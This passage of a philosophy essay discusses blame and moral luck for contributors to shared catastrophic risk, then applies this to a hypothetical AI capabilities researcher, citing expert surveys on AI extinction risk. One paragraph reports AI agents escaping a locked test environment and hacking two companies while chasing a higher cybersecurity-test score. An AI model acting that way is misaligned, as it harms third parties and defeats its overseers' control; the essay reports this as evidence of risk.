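One objection to Lewis's defence is that lotteries make most sense for things that can't be divided, such as a single kidney that two patients need, whereas a court could give everyone who takes the risk a shorter sentence. The defence also can't be extended to blame, because blaming people means judging their conduct, and losing a lottery doesn't change what they did. The lottery is even more obviously defective when the risk is extinction, because the heavy sentence applies only if the catastrophe happens, and then nobody is alive to serve it.

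Zimmerman's distinction between how much people are to blame and what they are to blame for remains the most useful idea in this debate. An account that Gunnemyr developed with Touborg helps to explain what people are to blame for. On this account, you are blameworthy for an act, an omission or an outcome if and only if your poor quality of will in relation to it was one of its causes. Roughly, you have a poor quality of will if you don't care enough about what matters morally, such as other people's lives.

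Suppose every team published because it cared too little about the danger. We can include the team that lost its file to a server fault after four others had published.

| Is the team to blame for this? | Each of five teams, no flaw | Each of five teams, flaw | Team whose upload failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to publish despite the 10% risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helping to expose everyone to the risk | Yes | Yes | No |
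| Everyone's death | No | Yes | No |

The teams in the unlucky world are to blame for the most things. But all the teams cared equally little and made the same choice, so the table gives us no reason to think some of them are worse than others.

### How people judge lucky and unlucky risk-takers

Nagel's puzzle assumes that most of us blame unlucky people more than lucky ones. Psychologists have tested whether we do.

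In three online experiments, Cushman asked 1,120 people to judge short stories. In one story, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. The versions differed in whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed she would, and whether the hand got burned. The outcome explained only 3% of the variation in how wrong people thought such acts were, but 22% in how much they blamed the person and 20% in how much punishment they assigned. The person's belief mattered more than the outcome for all three judgments, accounting for 62% of the variation in wrongness and 50% in blame.

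In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny's partner lets go of her piece of metal in time but picks up a different hot piece and is burned anyway. Strangely, people assigned *less* blame to someone who tried and failed to cause harm if the harm happened in another way than if it didn't happen at all. If they judge risks similarly, they would blame the team with the failed upload less if the other four teams' system destroyed a city than if it hurt nobody. That seems hard to justify, since the team did the same thing in both cases.

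Cushman's participants each judged several stories, but never two versions of the same one. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), argue that the philosophical puzzle is about people who compare a lucky person with an unlucky one. They wrote a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one ending the boy drowns, and in the other he is still standing there when she returns. Some participants read only one ending and others read both. A second story was about a toymaker who doesn't test his new paint for lead.

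When people saw both endings of the bath story, 87% gave the two mothers the same blame rating and 64% gave them the same punishment rating. For the toymaker story, the figures were 83% and 55%. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't have the intuition behind Nagel's puzzle, at least about blame.

People who saw only one ending did judge the unlucky person more harshly. Kneer and Machery traced much of this to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more likely once we know it happened. In a study with 566 participants, those who read that the boy drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was fine. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised the danger.

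Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tried to remove hindsight bias in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and two children. Some participants also read that an expert had told a court that the chance of a flood that year was 5%.

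The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Story | What participants read | Participants | Effect of outcome on blame | Effect of outcome on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | One ending | 196 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Bath | Both endings | 95 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
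| Toymaker | One ending | 254 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| Flood | One ending | 169 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Flood | Both endings | 84 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Flood | One ending and the expert's 5% | 169 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The expert's figure roughly halved the effect of the outcome on both blame and punishment. Both effects remained, even though participants no longer differed significantly in how likely they thought the flood had been or in how negligent they thought Ms Russel was. Over half still put the objective probability above 5%, so the expert hadn't fully convinced them. Asking people to think about the ending that didn't happen also reduced the effect on blame, from 0.94 to 0.48 in an experiment with 321 participants.

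Believing that outcomes shouldn't matter doesn't seem to prevent the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, found that outcomes had large effects on how people rated medical decisions (0.77 for a patient's decision and 1.1 for a physician's). The effect persisted among participants who agreed that they shouldn't consider the outcome.

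More recent work also finds that people's mental states matter a great deal. *Which Matters More* (2025) compared accidental, attempted and successful harms, and found that blame depended more on intention while praise depended more on outcome. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, notes that outcomes can also change what people think was in someone's mind. Studies that used stories about risk give mixed evidence for this. Kneer and Machery found no sign that people thought the unlucky mother knew more than the lucky one, but Kneer and Skoczeń found a small effect of the outcome (0.33) on whether people thought Ms Russel was aware of a substantial risk.

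### What the experiments can establish

These findings weaken Moore's case. If most people who compare the two mothers judge them equally blameworthy, he can't claim that considered opinion supports him on blame. He has more support on punishment, but people may punish results for reasons other than desert, such as deterrence.

The findings can't show who deserves blame, since most people could be wrong. A defender of Moore might also suspect that people who see both endings give matching answers only because they want to look consistent. On this view, people's reactions to a dead child tell us more about what they really think than their ratings of the two endings do. But if that reaction depends on overestimating how likely the accident was, it rests partly on a factual mistake, and we shouldn't base a theory of desert on it.

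It isn't always a mistake to judge people by results. Suppose we hear about a dangerous project but don't know what evidence its builders had. We think it equally likely that their evidence supported a 20% probability of disaster or a 2% probability. If a disaster follows, the probability that they had the more alarming evidence rises from 50% to

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%.

If there is no disaster, it falls to

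0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98) = 45%.

We could then reasonably think worse of the builders after a disaster, because we would have learned something about the risk they took. We would learn much less from a safe outcome. In our two worlds, however, we already know that both groups had the same evidence, so we can't learn anything more about how they behaved from the outcome.

These stories also differ from a shared risk of catastrophe. Kneer and Machery's participants were Americans judging one careless person at a time, and those who read both endings of the bath story always read the bad one first. Nobes (2023) points out that most researchers in this area have varied what people intended and what happened, and have paid less attention to negligence. The teams didn't intend any harm, and each was only one of several contributors. None of these experiments tested whether people blame five such teams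 differently when the system turns out to be sound.

### Blame for contributing to the risk

Much of this dispute matters less if we blame the teams for contributing to the risk rather than for the deaths. The teams in both worlds contributed to a 10% risk, and the lucky teams can't excuse themselves by pointing out that the system was sound.

A team's blame for the risk is therefore fixed when it publishes, before anyone knows the outcome, and the flaw can't change it. Luck still affects what the team is to blame *for*, since a server fault can stop it from contributing to any risk. But if Zimmerman is right, the fault doesn't make the team less to blame.

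How much a team is to blame depends on what it knew and what it could have found out. Reckless people are aware of the risk they take, whereas negligent people, on the definition that Kneer and Skoczeń use, *should* have been aware of it. Suppose three of the teams differ in the following ways:

- One team reads a report that puts the risk at 10% and publishes anyway. It is reckless.
- Another receives the report but never opens it. It is negligent.
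- The builder sends a third team a forged report, which no reasonable person would have questioned. This team is neither reckless nor negligent.

All three teams added the same amount of risk, but they aren't equally to blame. So we can't work out how blameworthy a team is from how many percentage points it added.

Alexander and Ferzan would excuse the second team as well as the third. They think people who haven't noticed a risk can't choose to disregard it, and so aren't culpable for imposing it. This seems right for a careful team that lost the report through an honest mistake. It is less convincing if the team left the report unopened because it didn't much care what was in it. On Gunnemyr and Touborg's account, that indifference can make the team blameworthy for the risk. And if the team suspected that the report contained bad news, it was aware of some risk, so even Alexander and Ferzan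 could find it culpable.

Torpman (2024), in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases*, lists four widely accepted conditions for being responsible for an outcome after the event: the person must have contributed to it, and must have done so voluntarily, foreseeably and avoidably. If the outcome has to be a catastrophe, the lucky teams do not meet the first condition, because there was no catastrophe to contribute to. Torpman mentions a suggestion by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that would avoid this result, namely that a person can be blameworthy even if her act was only a *potential* causal factor.

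We don't need to weaken the condition in this way if the outcome is the exposure to the risk. The reckless team contributed to that exposure in the ordinary sense, voluntarily and knowingly. On Torpman's account, the outcome was also avoidable for the team if it could have chosen otherwise. It could have chosen not to publish, even though the other four components would have been enough to keep the risk at 10%.

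Blame for a risk also doesn't require an injured victim. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, everyone alive can still reasonably resent the reckless team for exposing them to the risk, for the same reason that the sleeping woman could resent her housemate if she found out about the revolver.

### What the contributors owe

The lucky teams have no deaths or injuries to pay for, but they may still owe compensation if other people spent money because of the danger. For example, if a neighbouring country built shelters after hearing about the system, the teams have a duty to help cover its loss, even though nobody used the shelters.

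Their other duties depend on whether the danger has passed. Torpman distinguishes *retrospective* responsibility, which means deserving praise or blame for what one has done, from *prospective* responsibility, which means having to ensure that something happens. Prospective responsibility can be a responsibility to avoid doing wrong or to correct a wrong already done. A team that has published a dangerous component has a responsibility to correct that wrong for as long as the builder can still use the component.

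A team's obvious first step is to withdraw its component, if it still can, and refuse to help the builder further. But the builder can spare two components, so a team that quietly withdraws its own stops contributing without making anyone safer.

Torpman's discussion of prospective responsibility quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin, who says that to see to something, you must at least satisfy yourself that some process is under way that will bring it about, and check from time to time that it is still working. You don't have to do everything yourself, so a team could try to persuade the others to withdraw, ask a regulator to inspect the system, and follow up to make sure the inspection happens. Torpman also notes that people can fulfil such a responsibility even if they don't get the result they were aiming for. If the team does all this and the builder switches the system on anyway, the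 team may have fulfilled its responsibility, although it is still to blame for publishing.

Warning people is often the most useful thing a single contributor can do. Suppose the builder will go ahead unless at least three of the five teams object, and none does. Torpman applies the sufficient-set test to deliberate omissions as well as actions. Silence from any three teams is enough to ensure that fewer than three object, so each team's silence is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Each team therefore contributes to the risk a second time by keeping quiet. A team that objects avoids this even if the others stay silent.

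Contributors could also pay for insurance. Suppose the flaw would cause £10 billion of damage instead of killing everyone. With a 10% probability of a flaw, the expected damage is £1 billion, so if the five teams share the cost equally, each should pay £200 million into a fund before the builder switches the system on. Teams in both worlds would pay the same amount because they took the same risk, and the lucky ones wouldn't get their money back.

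Insurance is useless against extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The teams should spend the money on reducing the risk instead. If an inspection could lower the probability of a deadly flaw from 10% to 2%, they should pay for it before anyone asks uninvolved people to contribute. Barry and Øverland thought that Tom should bear more of the burden of rescuing Robinson than a passer-by should, and the same reasoning applies when there is still time to prevent a disaster.

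Once the danger has passed, the team no longer needs to warn anyone about this system or insure against the harm it might cause. Its prospective responsibility changes with the latest evidence, but its blame still depends on what it knew and could have known when it published. The team should admit what it did and publish what it learned about how the risk arose. This matters practically as well as morally because the five components are still available, and the next builder may combine them in a way that does have the flaw.

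## A researcher at an AI company

The five teams had a report that put the probability of a deadly flaw at 10%, and we knew how many components the builder needed. People who work at real AI companies don't have such precise information. Suppose Ruth works at one of these companies, on making its models more capable. She tests changes to how the company trains its models, and the successful changes go into the next model. Some experts think that a model of this kind could one day kill everyone, though perhaps none ever will.

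### What experts think the risk is

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited people who had published in six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%.

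These figures have several limitations. The researchers answered in December 2024, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. "Extinction or a similar loss of power" is also broader than extinction. The wording doesn't seem to affect the answers much, since all three versions of the question had a median of 5% or 10% in the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. But people who are good at building AI systems aren't necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect the world.

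Other groups have asked different questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% probability that, if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. An earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for the probability of extinction from AI this century.

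These answers are enough to make the risk foreseeable, even though nobody can derive a reliable probability from them. Unlike the team that received a forged report, Ruth can easily find out that many people in her field take the danger seriously.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. On average, they gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 12% if they take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

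The experts also rated how responsible different groups are for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). Companies that develop general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most risks, while members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3.

These ratings combine three questions: how far a group ought to take the lead, how able it is to help, and how far it "causes or contributes to the harms resulting from the risk materializing". A regulator can therefore get a 5 because of its duties and powers, even if it hasn't contributed to the risk. The last question is also about contributing to the harm rather than to the risk. So a developer's high rating shows that experts expect it to act, but doesn't measure how much risk it has added.

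The ratings apply to organisations, so we can't infer Ruth's responsibility from her employer's score. One expert rated developers as primarily responsible because they "decide the model design". That reason applies more strongly to whoever makes those decisions at Ruth's company than to most of its researchers.

Ruth might learn little about the risk from what companies publish. For *Unmitigated?*, a companion to the Delphi study, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. Among general-purpose AI developers, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they aren't publicly traded, and a company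 may work on a risk without mentioning it in public. Still, her employer's silence isn't evidence that Ruth has nothing to worry about.

### Whether she changes the probability

We can illustrate the difference Ruth makes with invented figures, which are not estimates for any real company. Suppose the probability of human extinction is 2 percentage points higher than it would be if Ruth's company didn't exist. The company has 1,000 researchers, so an equal share of the added risk is 0.002 percentage points per researcher. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to 160,000 expected deaths.

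But if Ruth had turned down the job, the company would have hired someone else. Suppose the replacement's work would have had 95% of the effect of Ruth's. Then by taking the job, Ruth raises the probability of extinction by 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million, which still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

The table shows what happens when we change one assumption and keep the rest.

| Assumption | Expected deaths from Ruth taking the job |
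|---|---|
| Original figures | 8,000 |
| The company adds 0.2 points of risk, not 2 | 800 |
| The company adds 10 points | 40,000 |
| Ruth contributes ten times as much as the average researcher | 80,000 |
| Replacement removes 50% of her effect | 80,000 |
| Replacement removes all of it | 0 |
| She also does safety work that lowers the risk by 0.0002 points, and her replacement would do none of it | 8,000 fewer deaths |
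| She does the same safety work, but her replacement would do 95% of it | 7,200 |

The 2-point figure is the most uncertain. Experts disagree widely about the total risk, and it is even harder to estimate how much of it one company adds. The figure could be negative if the company makes the whole industry more careful.

Dividing by 1,000 assumes that every researcher adds the same amount, and that removing one removes an equal share. But Ruth may mostly affect when the model is finished. If 1,000 researchers take a year to build it, and their speed is proportional to their number, 999 would take about nine hours longer. If someone who does 95% as much work replaced Ruth, the delay would be less than half an hour. Nearly all delays of that length would change nothing. Her expected effect depends on the small chance that someone would have used the extra time to find a fatal problem, just as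 the chicken buyer's depends on the small chance of triggering an order.

The 95% also doesn't account for where the replacement comes from or what Ruth would do instead. If the replacement leaves a rival company's capabilities team, the rival loses a researcher, so Ruth's decision to stay away does more good than we would estimate from the 95% alone. If the replacement leaves a safety team, her decision does less good and may even do harm. Her decision also does more good if she works on safety elsewhere than if she leaves the field.

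The last two rows of the table matter because people often apply the idea of replacement to the harm or the benefit of their work, but not to both. Ruth may say that the company would build the same models without her, and then take full credit for the safety work she does there. But if a replacement would also have done most of the safety work, she has to discount her credit for it too.

### Whether she is part of a hazard

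Suppose every researcher at the company does the same calculation. Each finds that taking the job leads to 8,000 expected deaths, for a total of 8 million. But the company adds 160 million expected deaths. No researcher's calculation includes the other 152 million, although the company could not have added the risk without its researchers.

The mismatch arises because the 95% is true of each researcher only while the others keep working and applicants are easy to find. If all 1,000 left, the company couldn't replace them all with equally good people. On the sufficient-set account, by contrast, Ruth's part depends on what her work did. Her potential replacement and the rival laboratory affect how much difference she makes, but they don't change the fact that the company used her work.

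Whether she contributed therefore depends on what happened to her results. Many research ideas fail, and if the company never used any of hers, she is in much the same position as the team whose upload failed, though a failed experiment can still help if it saves her colleagues from trying the same thing. If one of her training methods went into a model, it was probably a necessary element of some set of methods sufficient to make the model as capable as it is.

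It also depends on whether the model is a hazard. If the model could cause a catastrophe, Ruth is a non-superfluous part of a hazard that already exists. If it is too weak for that, she has only helped to build a product, though her methods may have made a dangerous successor more likely, because researchers build each model on what they learned from earlier ones. In that case she contributed to a risk before any hazard existed, like the teams whose builder was still looking for money.

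### Whether she makes a catastrophe easier to reach

If a catastrophe is possible but not certain, Ruth's work easily passes Nefsky's test for whether an act could help to cause it. How secure the risk is tells us more. Suppose the company needs at least 800 researchers to carry on, and nobody replaces those who leave. Then 201 of the 1,000 would have to leave to stop it. If Ruth had already left, only 200 more would have to, so by staying she makes the risk slightly more secure. If the company can replace people from a long list of applicants, many more people would have to refuse the work. The applicants also make the risk more secure, although they haven't contributed to it.

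Her influence could be much greater if she publishes a method that other companies can copy. The method would remain available even if her own company shut down. A researcher who keeps such results private may do less to bring a catastrophe closer than one who publishes the same work, even if their employers build equally dangerous models.

### Whether she is complicit

Ruth is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong that her employer commits. The wrong would be exposing everyone to a risk of extinction without sufficient reason, so we need to ask what reason the company has.

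Joe Carlsmith wrote one of the most careful public discussions of this, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He used to work on AI risk at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help write the document that specifies how its model, Claude, should behave. He thinks there is a double-digit probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing extinction or playing an important role in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should "face this fact directly". He believes no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on everyone.

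Carlsmith denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. Some people would also cite national security, but in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership.

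Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. This is consistent with his view that Anthropic could help cause human extinction. A careful company can make extinction less likely overall and still be the company that causes it, just as Suzy made the bottle less likely to break and then broke it.

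So whether someone else would do the work matters for both the company and Ruth. If another company would otherwise build something more dangerous, Ruth's employer may have a sufficient reason to continue, in which case it does no wrong that she could be complicit in. But the company can't use this defence in the invented example, because we measured its 2 points against a world without it, so the figure already includes the effect of what its rivals would do.

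Ruth's own replaceability doesn't protect her from complicity in the same way. Katz's shopper doesn't avoid complicity by buying from a chain too large to notice her. Similarly, if Ruth's company is wronging everyone, she doesn't avoid complicity just because it could easily replace her. Even if she is complicit, how much blame she deserves depends on what she knows, why she stays and how large her part is.

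### Harm that has already happened

Some harms from AI have already occurred, and they are easier to analyse. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Saeri and colleagues also mention privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud, which harm people every day.

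If Ruth had helped train the agents in the July incident, we could apply the ordinary sufficient-set test. The break-in happened, so we could ask whether the skills she gave the models helped make it possible. If they did, she would have contributed to a harm with identifiable victims, whom her employer might owe compensation. She might not be much to blame, since the people who ran the test and built its barriers had more control over whether the agents escaped.

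Someone who contributed to the break-in has not, for that reason alone, contributed to anyone's death, so we shouldn't treat such a harm as a small part of a future extinction. But the incident is evidence about the larger risk. It shows that a company can lose control of its own agents during a test, and in many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, losing control is one of the necessary steps. A researcher who had thought it very unlikely should now raise her estimate, and if she goes on working as before, she does so knowing more about the danger.

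### The case for staying

Ruth could accept all of this and still think she should stay. Her best argument starts from the competition between AI companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that in July 2026 employees of these companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work on ways of slowing AI development, in case a slowdown is ever needed, but didn't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagree about a good deal. But the statement says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

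If a whole company can't slow the race by itself, Ruth certainly can't do it by resigning. But she can influence who does the work. If all the researchers who worry about the risk leave, their employers will have only people who worry less. During training, someone has to notice an alarming result, understand what it means and persuade a manager to delay a release. Ruth can do that only if she knows the models well and her colleagues trust her judgment. Some of her work may also make models both safer and more useful, for instance by making them follow instructions more reliably. When governments want to know how dangerous the technology is, they will need advice from people who have built it.

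The figures support this argument more than one might expect. If Ruth's replacement would do 95% of the harm she does, she only needs to lower the risk by a little over one in a million, in ways her replacement wouldn't, to do more good than harm. One well-timed objection to a dangerous release could lower it by far more.

This is a good argument for some researchers, but it relies on facts about Ruth that may not be true. It works only if she is more cautious than the person who would replace her and her caution affects what the company does. If she keeps her worries to herself, she does the same work as someone without them.

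It also matters whether Ruth could do the protective work without the capabilities work. Carlsmith gives examples of good things AI companies can do, such as publishing safety research and supporting regulation, but a researcher can help with most of these without making models more capable. His own job, for example, is to help decide how a model should behave. If Ruth could move to her company's safety team, she can't use her protective work to justify her capabilities work, just as the drug company couldn't use its pill's benefits to excuse an avoidable side effect.

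She should also compare staying with her best alternative. One reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that he had ignored the obvious option of working for an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its competitors. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

Money makes it harder for Ruth to judge any of this fairly. In a comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company, arguing that people who evaluate a model shouldn't lose huge sums if they find it unsafe to continue. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave. The problem is worse for Ruth because nobody can measure an effect of one in a million, so if she overestimates how much safer she makes the company, she is unlikely to discover the mistake.

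Leaving would also do more than withdraw Ruth's labour. Jacob Coxon, whose job was similar to hers, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

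Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon's announcement prompted other researchers at leading AI companies to speak up, and that one of his posts had more than 24 million views within two days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Even if Anthropic replaced Coxon the next day, that didn't undo the effect of his warning. The 95% in Ruth's calculation covers only the work she would no longer do.

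People who stay can also give warnings, and more than once, but they may have more to lose. On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the statement's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 people listed, 267 had signed anonymously.

Finally, Ruth doesn't have to decide alone. Carlsmith considers the idea that each AI company should act as it wants all of them to act. He replies that some competitors say they will continue whatever others do, so a company that stops can't expect them to follow. This reply is less convincing for colleagues who share the same worries. If the company needs at least 800 of its 1,000 researchers and couldn't quickly replace those who left, Ruth could promise to leave if 200 others do. She would lose nothing unless enough people joined her, and if they did, it would no longer matter that each of them alone was replaceable.
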